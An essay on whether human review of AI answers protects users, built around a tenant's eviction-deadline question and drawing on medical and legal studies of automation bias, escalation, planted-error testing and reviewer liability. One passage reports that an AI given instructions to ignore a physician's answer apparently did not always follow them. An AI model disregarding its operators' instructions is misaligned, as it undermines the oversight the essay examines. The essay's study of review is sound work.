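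A medical trial gives another reason to consider more than whether the reviewer is licensed. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a form of escalation on 60 simulated cases. An AI system called g-AMIE interviewed actors playing patients but gave them no diagnosis or treatment advice. It then wrote up the case and drafted a message to the patient, which an experienced physician had to approve before it was sent.

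For comparison, a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and a group of early-career doctors did the AI's part of the job under the same rules. The first group kept to the rule against giving advice in 91.7% of consultations, compared with 71.7% for the doctors, and an automatic grader marked its leading diagnosis correct more often (63.3% against 53.3%). Nobody had trained the doctors for this unusual task, and both groups were interviewing patients, not reviewing the AI's work. Still, where the law allows charity advisers to review, one who reads eviction notices every day may be a better reviewer than a solicitor who rarely sees one.

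The reviewer's independence also matters. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI output, and a lawyer whose employer counts approvals per hour has a reason to review less carefully. An outside law firm would face less of this pressure, but it may not be able to change an answer in the service's own system unless the service gives it that authority.

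Adding a second reviewer can create a risk that each will leave the work to the other, as Gaube and colleagues found when they applied their framework to hiring. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India that Vedadi and colleagues describe, avoids this by having nurse-midwives vote on questions the chatbot cannot answer, but each answer then takes several people's time. For most deadline questions, one named lawyer is probably enough.

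### Whether the reviewer or the AI goes first

The lawyer could work out the tenant's deadline before seeing the AI's answer, or start from "28 days" and correct it if it's wrong. Making people think before they can accept a suggestion is called cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions with people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing a suggestion and an explanation, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

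Later results are more mixed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) had people check AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained errors, and counted both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. One of the methods had some advantage in accuracy, but not consistently, and results depended heavily on the task.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The other group answered first, pasted their answer into the system and could then revise it. The system could compare the physician's answer with its own and criticise each diagnosis.

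Physicians scored 85% on average when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% for the answers they wrote without AI. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. This group also took about a minute less per case (631 seconds against 688), although this difference was not significant either.

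This is some evidence against making the reviewer go first, but the researchers did not insert errors into the AI's advice. The AI alone averaged 87%, so physicians who relied on it would usually do better. The trial therefore does not show in which order reviewers catch more mistakes when the advice is bad, which is what matters for the tenant.

The order affected the AI as well. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases. All three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first and 3% when the AI had. The AI had instructions to ignore the physician's answer, but apparently it did not always follow them. Escalation can avoid this problem, because the AI has already answered by the time the lawyer starts. The service only has to hide "28 days" until the lawyer has entered a date.

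For the tenant's question, entering a date first adds very little work, since a careful lawyer would look up the period anyway. If the lawyer's date differs from the AI's, the lawyer knows to look again. They may still defer to the AI, as some physicians did with CORA, so it makes sense to ask for a reason before they abandon their own date. Entering a date first does not help if both dates are wrong in the same way.

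Going first takes much more work when the AI has written a long letter. Editing the draft instead can also be slow. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes research on 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians. Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages by using AI drafts. He thinks a physician who has to change 75% of a draft may spend longer than they would writing from scratch, although the researchers have not yet measured editing time.

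One draft reply to a woman with constant nausea suggested that her acid reflux medicine might require a change in diet. Her physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant, which a reviewer who only improved the draft's wording would not have asked.

Edits don't always improve a good draft. In the g-AMIE trial, independent physicians judged that the physicians' edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in about 7% of cases and reduced it in about 22%. Some of this may reflect different views about what a note is for. For a long legal letter, a sensible compromise would be for the lawyer to read the tenant's notice and list the points the letter must cover before opening the draft. I expect this would catch more omissions than editing alone, but nobody seems to have tested it on legal letters.

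### What the reviewer sees

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises an experiment in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while clickable sources made people more likely to accept right suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones. In other research it describes, explanations reduced blind acceptance only if they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

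A lawyer asked to confirm a 28-day period can settle the question in a minute or two with a photograph of the notice beside the relevant section of the statute. An explanation such as "This is a standard notice, so the standard period applies" gives the lawyer a reason to agree but nothing to check.

The assistant that Worledge and colleagues built for debt cases follows this principle. It first extracts quotations from the case file, and software confirms that each one appears there. The AI then writes its recommendation using the quotations that passed. This prevents invented quotations, although a real one can still be irrelevant. The assistant saved students about 30% of their time on several requirements that involved searching many pages for a fact.

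Leaving out the AI's verdict may also help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked whether sentences were factually correct. They relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict with either its evidence and reasoning or its confidence. Help that pointed less strongly to an answer misled them less. A lawyer could see the notice and the statute without the AI's answer of "28 days", but would then benefit less when the AI was right.

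A confidence signal can still help reviewers decide what to check. After finding that physicians trained in AI were vulnerable to flawed advice, Qazi and colleagues tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. As in the earlier study, the 72 physicians assessed six written cases and could consult an AI's advice, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three cases for all the physicians, and one group also saw two cues.

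The first cue gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The second was a traffic light based on three models' average confidence in that particular recommendation. The trial's registration lists the models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

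Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is one of the more promising results for reviewers because the cues take seconds to read and a service can produce them automatically. But the true benefit could be quite small, and the trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure.

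The traffic light may also have looked better than it would in practice, because researchers planted the errors and GPT-5.1 was checking mistakes it had not made itself. If three models all give the tenant the same wrong deadline of 28 days, the light could be green. The overall score can also rise even when physicians reject some good advice, since large gains on flawed cases can outweigh small losses on sound ones.

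A plain warning requires even fewer resources. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked students and online volunteers to classify images of fictitious tissue samples by their main colour. The AI was wrong on 10 of 60 samples, always of the same type. The warning in the first experiment stated that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, while the warning in the other two stated more generally that AI can be biased and make mistakes.

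Share of wrong answers on the samples where the AI was wrong:

| Experiment | AI without warning | AI with warning | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 29% | 13% | not tested |
| 2 (198 volunteers) | about 30% | 17% | not tested |
| 3 (243 volunteers) | 35% | 32% | 4% |

The warning helped in the first two experiments, but in the third its effect was small enough to be due to chance. People with the AI made about eight times as many mistakes on these samples as people without it, whether or not they had read a warning. The wording of the warning may matter. In the first experiment, a third group was told that the AI was 80% correct, and its members made errors 20% of the time, a rate between those of the other two groups.

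Vicente and Matute found little sign that warnings made people reject good advice. In the third experiment, on similar samples where the AI was right, warned participants made errors 5% of the time and unwarned participants 3%. But these participants could see the right answer for themselves, whereas a lawyer who is unsure about the law may respond to the same warning by rejecting correct dates.

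### How much time a review gets

Suppose a service escalates 195 answers a day and a proper review takes 20 minutes, which is long enough to read the notice, look up the law and ask the tenant a question. The service would need 65 hours of review a day, or 11 reviewers working six hours each. If each review took four minutes, it would need 13 hours, or about two reviewers.

Few services would plan for four-minute reviews, but a backlog can force them to work that quickly. If this service hires five reviewers, they complete 90 reviews a day at 20 minutes each and leave 105 unfinished. After three working weeks, 1,575 answers are waiting. A tenant who joins the queue then will wait more than 17 working days, by which time a 14-day deadline will have passed.

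The manager could hire six more people, escalate fewer answers or ask reviewers to work faster. Working faster costs nothing extra and can start the next morning. Reviewers would need to spend no more than about nine minutes on each answer to keep up, and less than that to clear the backlog. At four minutes each, they would clear it in just over six days. The waiting time would then look excellent, and the manager would have no obvious reason to slow reviews down again.

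The Superior Court of Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgment in debt cases. Its attorneys have about four minutes for each file, and the files that Worledge and colleagues studied averaged 55 pages. Law students the researchers had trained took 14.1 minutes per case. Their audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment found that 4% should have failed, 10% should have led to a smaller judgment and 32% needed corrections before judgment.

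Besides having more time, the students were probably helped to find these defects by detailed guidelines and by the way the final result for each case combined three students' judgments. Still, four minutes seems too short for anyone to check more than a dozen legal requirements properly.

Better tools reduce the staffing problem but don't remove it. If an assistant saved 26% of the time, as it did for the law students, the 20-minute reviews would need about eight people instead of 11. In the g-AMIE trial, physicians reviewed a case in about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. But the AI's long notes were tiring to read and took slightly longer to review than the human clinicians' notes.

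It seems sensible to review the most urgent cases first. The service may not know which those are, so it should sort the queue by the earliest deadline that could apply to each case. If it sorts by the deadlines the AI gave, a tenant wrongly told they have 28 days will wait behind everyone correctly told they have 14.

### While the tenant waits

The safest time to correct a wrong answer is before the tenant has seen it. g-AMIE told patients that a physician would see the conversation and gave them no diagnosis while they waited. A second AI agent checked each message for medical advice before it was sent. When a patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but said it could not discuss specific possibilities.

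Raters found no individual medical advice in 90% of g-AMIE's consultations, and no clear case of it in the rest. A legal service could similarly withhold the date by which a tenant must reply to a notice until a lawyer has checked it. A message such as "We are checking your question" would not be enough, because the tenant would still need to know that the notice is urgent, when the lawyer will answer and what to do if no answer arrives.

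The lawyer needs the facts behind the question. Physicians in the g-AMIE trial saw a structured note alongside the full conversation. They needed the conversation because AI notes can be wrong. One note left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then listed the absence of that pain as evidence against a gallbladder problem. For the tenant, the lawyer should have a photograph of the notice, the date it arrived and the tenant's own words, as well as any summary.

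Even with a complete record, a reviewer may need to contact the person who asked for advice. The physicians could approve the message, edit it or ask for a follow-up consultation, but several wanted a more flexible way to contact the patient. A housing lawyer might likewise need to check when the notice arrived.

### When the tenant has already seen the answer

Some services will show the AI's answer immediately and correct it later. Mo, a medical chatbot from the health company Alan, works roughly like this. According to Vedadi and colleagues, a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over the conversation. This limit leaves patients little time to act on a mistake, but it requires doctors to be available whenever the chatbot is.

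After several days, the tenant may already have agreed something with the landlord, so a correction needs more than the new date. The tenant could also take a new date on its own as a second opinion. The message should say that the earlier answer was wrong, give the correct date and ask what the tenant has done since. If the tenant does not confirm that they have read it, someone should call them.

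Vicente and Matute's experiments suggest that an AI's first answer can keep influencing people after they stop using it. In the third experiment, the researchers switched the AI off partway through. Participants who had used it without a warning still made errors on 24% of the samples it used to get wrong, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. Nobody had told them about the AI's mistake, so a clear correction might greatly reduce the effect. Reviewers could be affected too, and might start giving a wrong date themselves after approving it often enough.

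If the real deadline has already passed by the time the lawyer corrects the answer, the lawyer also has to explain how to ask the court to accept a late reply, and the tenant may need a representative. A service that corrects answers after delivery should have that help ready.

### What a "reviewed" label does

A label such as "Reviewed by a solicitor" could persuade the tenant to believe the correction. Some evidence suggests that professional labels increase trust. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), 100 participants rated medical answers with randomly chosen labels. They trusted accurate AI answers more when these were labelled "Doctor" than when they were labelled "AI" or "Doctor assisted by AI". The "Doctor" label had no detectable effect on trust in inaccurate AI answers, and labels made little difference to most other ratings.

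*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) also found that people trusted text labeled as human more than text labeled as AI, although they trusted text that AI had actually written more than text from professionals. These studies labeled answers by who wrote them, so they are only indirect evidence about labeling an answer as checked by a professional. If "Doctor assisted by AI" is the closest comparison, a "reviewed" label may add less trust than services hope.

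A "reviewed" label could stop tenants from checking answers themselves. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong. Without review, one in five tenants who get a wrong answer finds the mistake, so 40 rely on a wrong answer. With the label, only one in 20 finds it. If reviewers catch a third of the errors, about 32 tenants still rely on a wrong answer, fewer than without review. If they catch only a tenth, about 43 do, more than without review. In this example, reviewers have to catch about 16% of errors to make up for the checking that the label discourages.

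That is a low bar because so few of these tenants would have found the mistake themselves. It is higher when users can easily check, such as when the notice states the deadline. A more specific label would reduce the risk by telling the tenant what still needs attention: "A housing solicitor checked your reply date against your notice. They did not check whether you have a defence."

### Who takes the blame

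If the lawyer approves 28 days and the tenant loses the home, the lawyer is the obvious person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human in an automated system can end up taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Her term compares this to the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, except that the nearest person absorbs the blame and the technological system is protected.

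One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light indicated that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, but the operators received much of the blame. A lawyer with four minutes and no copy of the notice would be in a similar position.

There is still a good case for holding the reviewer responsible. A lawyer who risks nothing by approving a wrong date has less reason to check the statute. The lawyer also knows far more than the tenant and usually has insurance. The tenant should not have to work out which part of a complicated system failed before claiming compensation.

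Responsibility alone does not produce careful review. Vedadi and colleagues told the overseeing physicians to act as if they would have to answer for what happened to the patient, but independent physicians judged their decisions appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE cases. Real liability might have made them more careful, but they also depended on g-AMIE's interview, which covered 64.2% of the warning signs on the examiners' lists. Even good clinicians would not ask about all of them, but it would be harsh to blame an overseeing physician for missing a symptom that never came up in the interview.

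Supporters of reviewer liability can reply that senior doctors already answer for the work of nurses and junior colleagues. But a senior doctor can get to know a colleague's weaknesses and supervise them more closely when needed. A lawyer reviewing answers from an AI that changes every few months has less chance to do so.

Liability can also make reviewers too cautious. If a wrong approval could end the lawyer's career and an unhelpful refusal has no consequences for them, the lawyer's safest reply to every tenant is "see a solicitor". The tenant would then wait for a review and receive the same referral the chatbot could have given at the start.

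Dividing responsibility according to control would be fairer. The lawyer should be responsible for ignoring a notice that was on the screen, and the service should be responsible for leaving the notice out or allowing four minutes for a 20-minute job. The tenant could claim against the service in either case, and the service could then recover money from a careless lawyer. A lawyer who lacks the notice or the time should be free to refuse approval, and the service should then tell the tenant that nobody has confirmed the date.

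## Measuring whether review protects users

Dividing responsibility settles who pays for a mistake, but a service also needs to know how many mistakes its review prevents. The first three conditions for protecting a tenant are selection, detection and timely correction, and their rates multiply:

share of wrong answers corrected in time = selection rate × catch rate × share of corrections delivered in time.

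### The arithmetic for 1,000 answers

In a hypothetical example, a service answers 1,000 tenants and gets 100 answers wrong. Its triggers send 60 of the wrong answers to reviewers, along with 135 of the 900 right ones. The reviewers catch 30 of the 60 errors, and 27 of those 30 corrections arrive in time. The formula gives the same result, since 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. None of the three rates looks disastrous, but together they leave 73 of the 100 wrong answers uncorrected or corrected too late.

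Reviewers also spoil 4% of the right answers they see. That is 4% of 135, so they add about five new errors.

Not every tenant acts on what they read, so we need to count the wrong answers that tenants act on. Suppose they act on 60% of unreviewed answers and 80% of reviewed ones, because a professional's approval adds some trust. Suppose also that everyone whose correction comes late has already acted. Without review, tenants would act on 60 of the 100 wrong answers. The table shows the results with review if reviewers catch 50% or 80% of the errors.

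| What happened to the answer | Share acted on | Answers (50% caught) | Acted on | Answers (80% caught) | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, never escalated | 60% | 40 | 24 | 40 | 24 |
| Wrong, approved by the reviewer | 80% | 30 | 24 | 12 | 9.6 |
| Wrong, corrected too late | 100% | 3 | 3 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Wrong, corrected in time | 0% | 27 | 0 | 43.2 | 0 |
| Right, spoiled by the reviewer | 80% | 5.4 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
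| Total acted on | | | about 55 | | about 43 |

So reviewers who catch half of the errors correct 27 of them in time, but the number of wrong answers that tenants act on falls only from 60 to about 55. Most of the benefit disappears because tenants are more likely to follow a wrong answer once a reviewer has approved it. If approval did not increase trust, the number would fall to about 48.

If reviewers caught one-third of the errors they saw, roughly the share that physicians caught in the AI-drafted messages, the total would be about 62, slightly worse than with no review. Under these assumptions, review helps by this measure only if reviewers catch more than about 39% of the errors they see.

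Better triggers would help little until reviewers improve. If the service escalated 80 of the wrong answers instead of 60 and reviewers still caught half, the total would fall only from 55 to about 52. Raising the catch rate to 80% would bring it down to 43.

Review also leads tenants to act on more right answers, a benefit that a count of errors leaves out. In the example, they act on 540 right answers without review and about 584 with review and a 50% catch rate. More than half of this gain comes from the extra trust tenants place in right answers that a reviewer has approved. If a tenant who ignores a correct deadline is likely to miss it, this gain could matter more than the small fall in wrong answers.

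*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) uses similar arithmetic to simulate review in the American food assistance programme. The simulation assumes that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. When reviewers saw only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions met the simulation's target with either rate lowered to 60%, and 21 met it with either rate raised to 100%. When ordinary review was added, which can also find errors in unflagged cases, 24 or 25 jurisdictions met the target with either rate at 60%, and 27 met it with either rate at 100%.

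That simulation multiplies the two rates, so its result is the same whichever one improves. But which one improves matters to the tenants, because an error that passes review is more persuasive than one nobody reviewed.

### Why override rates mislead

A service can easily count how often reviewers change the AI's answer, but this override rate is weak evidence of whether review works unless the service also knows the number of errors.

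If reviewers change 2% of the 195 escalated answers, they change about four. Even if all four changes are right, reviewers have caught only four of the 60 errors, a catch rate of less than 7%. But if the AI had made only four errors in the 195 answers, the same 2% change rate could mean that reviewers caught every one.

A high override rate can mislead too. The reviewers who catch half of the errors change 30 wrong answers and about five right ones, for an override rate of 18%. Someone who changed 18% of the answers at random would catch about 11 errors and spoil 24 right answers.

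*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the same point about high correction rates and recommends reading them together with reviews of individual cases. Williams similarly notes that when reviewers accept most first drafts, it could mean that the tool is reliable or that the reviewers are lenient. The 80% approval rate for Caddy, the Citizens Advice assistant, could reflect either.

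Override rates are still useful as a warning. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*, the Dutch data protection authority recommends tracking them as a starting point for investigation. If the rate fell from 18% to 5% in the month that caseloads doubled, and nobody had changed the AI, a manager should suspect that reviewers had stopped checking properly.

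In *Human review*, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, expects organisations to log each override and the reason for it. An auditor can use the reasons to judge whether each change was right, and so find answers that reviewers made worse. The auditor cannot use this log to find errors that reviewers approved.

Complaints are no better as a measure. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that people may stay silent because they do not know how to object or because they fear the consequences.

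### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A service can plant errors, as researchers do, to measure what share of them its reviewers catch. The reviewers should not know which answers are tests, and the planted errors should include both false statements and missing information.

Tests of review should take particular care to include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. A test without omissions would not have revealed the systems' most obvious shared weakness, though the figures are for AI reviewers and are not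 estimates for lawyers.

The measured catch rate also depends on the mix of planted errors. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of false statements and 20% of omissions. A test with equal numbers of each gives a catch rate of 50%, but if three-quarters of the AI's real errors are omissions, the true rate is 35%. Litvak acknowledges not knowing how closely the planted errors resembled natural ones, or how common each kind is in real papers. A legal service can make its test more realistic by planting copies of its own AI's mistakes, in proportions taken from an audit of randomly chosen answers. That audit is also the way to measure the selection rate, because planted errors lack the low confidence that the AI might have assigned to its own mistakes.

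The test should include answers that are right, preferably some that look wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test that scores only the errors caught rewards suspicion. A reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The paper uses a measure from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell wrong from right from the general willingness to object:

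*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

Here *H* is the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects, *F* is the share of right answers the reviewer changes, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A score of zero means the reviewer cannot tell wrong answers from right ones. The reviewers who correct half of the wrong answers and change 4% of the right ones score 1.75. A reviewer who corrects 80% of the wrong answers but changes half of the right ones scores 0.84. On the 195 escalated answers, that reviewer would correct 48 errors and introduce about 68.

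*EduPanel* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors.

The experts rarely changed their own ratings, doing so 21% of the time when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right. Keeping a rating may have been the correct response to a bad suggestion. But a reviewer can notice an error without acting on it, so a test of legal reviewers should score the answer that would have gone to the tenant.

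### Realistic error rates and workloads

Planted-error experiments usually contain far more errors than ordinary work. The best evidence that this matters comes from breast screening. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a test case. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer.

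The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work but 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work were found by all six laboratory readers. Evans and colleagues accept that the two settings differed in other ways, but one would expect radiologists to try harder when they believe the patients are real.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the average shift may be inflated. If lawyers respond similarly, a test in which half the answers are wrong will overstate both how many errors they catch and how many right answers they spoil.

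This evidence supports Biro and colleagues' suggestion that reviewers miss errors partly because errors are rare, although it concerns images, and reading legal advice may be different. It also suggests that escalation gives reviewers more reason to stay alert than reading every answer would, because more of the answers they see are wrong. In the example, 31% of escalated answers are wrong, compared with 10% of all answers.

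Planting errors can change how reviewers behave. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays that always contained a T, with feedback after each, helped students find it in the ordinary displays. In a later experiment with two possible targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays.

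A service that mostly plants wrong deadlines may therefore train its reviewers to look for wrong deadlines without making them any better at noticing a missing warning. The measured catch rate could also drop once the tests stop. Planted cases are not a dependable remedy either, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

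The test answers should arrive in the usual queue and get the usual review time. A lawyer who catches 80% of errors with 20 minutes per answer may catch far fewer with four. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) suggests weighing such trade-offs by dividing the time saved by the number of extra errors that get through. If four-minute reviews save 16 minutes each and let through five more errors per 100 answers, they are worthwhile only if an error takes less than 320 minutes to correct. A missed eviction deadline would usually take far longer, if it can be corrected at all.

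### Comparing outcomes with and without review

A catch rate cannot show what would have happened without the reviewer, since some tenants would have found the mistake themselves. The service therefore needs a comparison group whose answers nobody reviews. Lijo proposes that an independent auditor check the finished work from both groups without knowing which is which. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends periodically testing reviewers without the system's output, which helps separate errors caused by deference from those caused by gaps in their knowledge.

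A check on what the tenants did should follow the audit. Court records may show whether a tenant replied on time, and a phone call may reveal whether the tenant read the correction. Relying on a survey would be risky, because tenants who lost their homes may be the hardest to reach.

Outcome trials need many participants to detect a small effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong answers acted on from 60 to 55 per 1,000, a trial would need about 34,000 tenants in each group. Detecting a fall from 60 to 43 would take about 2,600 in each. Few legal charities could run the larger trial, so planted errors are the more practical way to find a weak step in the process, although they cannot measure its final effect on tenants.

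Planted-error tests also have to be reasonably large. If reviewers catch 25 of 50 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 36% to 64%. Tenants in the example would act on about 61 wrong answers at the low end of that range, compared with 60 without review, and about 49 at the high end, so the service could not tell from a test of this size whether its review was helping.

With 400 planted errors, the margin is about five percentage points either way, narrowing the range to 53 to 57 wrong answers. To measure false statements and omissions separately, the service could plant 200 of each, with a margin of about seven points for each kind. These margins assume that the results are independent. If the same two lawyers handle all 400, the test estimates their performance much more precisely than the service's overall performance.

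When real errors are rare, it is hard to run a large test at a realistic error rate. Suppose 1% of the answers that reviewers see are wrong, and the service plants no more than one error per 100 answers. It would need about 40,000 reviews to plant 400 errors. At 20 minutes per answer, five reviewers would need more than 440 working days. The service could plant errors more often, but the measured catch rate would then probably be too high. Where 31% of escalated answers are already wrong, as in the example, planting one more error in every ten answers would change reviewers' expectations much less.

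### The ethics of planting errors in live advice

A reviewer might approve a planted "28 days" that then reaches a real tenant. A service should never take this risk and can avoid it. Evans and colleagues used fictitious patient details and blocked the test cases from the official reports. The hospital's ethics board approved the study, and the radiologists consented without knowing which cases were tests. Radiologists who tried to file a final abnormal report on a test case learned then that the patient was not real.

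Regulators also suggest testing human review with deliberate errors. The EDPS checklist includes planted anomalies, but only when they will not affect individuals or impair the reviewers' performance. The ICO lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option to make sure human review is meaningful.

To test its lawyers' review, a legal service could invent a tenant, a notice and a question, and program the system not to send any answer. Someone would also have to play the tenant on the phone, because a careful lawyer may call to ask when the notice arrived. If the fictitious tenant cannot answer, the test will penalise the lawyers who check most thoroughly.

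Even a harmless test uses time that real tenants need. Reviewing 400 planted errors and 400 right answers at 20 minutes each would take about 267 hours, which could otherwise go to 800 real answers. A large service that may use the results for years can justify this more easily than a charity with two advisers, which could test itself on fewer, closed cases.

Reviewers also have interests, so they should know that they will be tested and what the service will do with the results. In airport security, software projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags, and American screeners who score below a monthly standard must take extra training. Requiring this seems fair if the screeners have proper working conditions. But a service that gives its lawyers four minutes and no copy of the notice would do better to fix those conditions than to discipline the lowest scorers.

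The comparison group is a harder problem because some tenants go without a review that might have saved their home. If there are too few reviewers to check every answer, choosing at random which tenants get a review is at least as fair as first come, first served, and it lets researchers measure whether review works. But withholding an available review would be wrong if the AI's answer to a tenant already looks mistaken.

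### New York's demand for review without evidence

Many legal institutions already require review, but few have results from tests like these. Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, examined the state's court rules, policies and professional guidance on AI. To review AI output as carefully as these require, a lawyer would need to know how often a tool fails at a particular task, how badly, and how likely someone is to notice. Williams finds no adequate evidence on any of the three. The existing studies are hard to compare, and they do not grade the severity of errors or measure whether reviewers detect them.

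Williams argues that instead of gathering this evidence, institutions prescribe training, checklists, pilots and approval procedures, which are easy to document. They also leave measurement to people with little capacity to do it. Guidance for New York's legal aid organisations tells them to establish their own error rates, and one judge improvised a test of an AI tool while deciding a case.

One of Williams's examples is *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 federal case in Mississippi. A law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers filed documents containing hallucinations anyway. Williams blames the policy for not specifying how much verification the tool and task required. That explanation is not entirely convincing, because a lawyer should know to look up a case before citing it, whatever the tool's error rate. The example is better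 evidence that a policy does not guarantee compliance.

The argument about omissions is stronger. Checking a text cannot reveal what is missing from it, so Williams concludes that such checking cannot fulfil the duty of review, even in principle. Naito adds that a summary containing only true statements can reverse the meaning of its source by leaving things out.

A reviewer can still detect some omissions without starting again. A lawyer with the notice and a list of what every deadline answer must contain can find the missing warning in a minute. But the lawyer finds it by comparing the answer with those documents, so a rule that requires only careful reading of the answer would not be enough. The list also cannot cover unusual facts that nobody thought to include.

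A defender of New York's rules could argue that courts cannot wait for perfect evidence and that procedure is the best protection available for now. Williams cites a New York judge who concluded that courts currently have only evidence of process, such as draft histories and prompt logs. The defender's argument is a good one against abolishing review until researchers have measured its effect. Looking up citations catches some errors even if no one knows the exact rate, and a judge deciding whether a lawyer was careless needs to know what the lawyer did.

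Human review should be tested as well as logged. A log can show that a lawyer had a tenant's answer open for 20 minutes, but not whether lawyers given 20 minutes usually notice a wrong deadline. *VITAL* (2026), by Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, proposes that drug companies assess the risk of an AI agent before counting any safeguards, and then test human review as part of the workflow. The framework itself still needs evaluation, but it does not assume that adding a reviewer reduces the risk.

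Lawyers who use software to find relevant documents in a large collection can have people label a sample and measure how many relevant documents the software missed. American courts have accepted such methods for over a decade. Williams doubts that this approach transfers easily to generative AI, because each document the AI writes is unique, checking one may take as long as writing it, and a single invented citation can be unacceptable however low the average error rate.

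Those difficulties are serious for a long legal brief but much smaller for the tenant's question. Many tenants ask how long they have to reply, a housing lawyer can establish the right answer, and a service can count how often the AI and its reviewers get it wrong. Charities could share a private bank of notices, questions and planted errors instead of each inventing a test. Housing lawyers would update the bank when the law changed and replace its contents before reviewers learned the answers. Each charity would still have to test its own reviewers, because a catch rate measured when reviewers have 20 minutes and can see the notice does not apply to an office that gives them four minutes without it.
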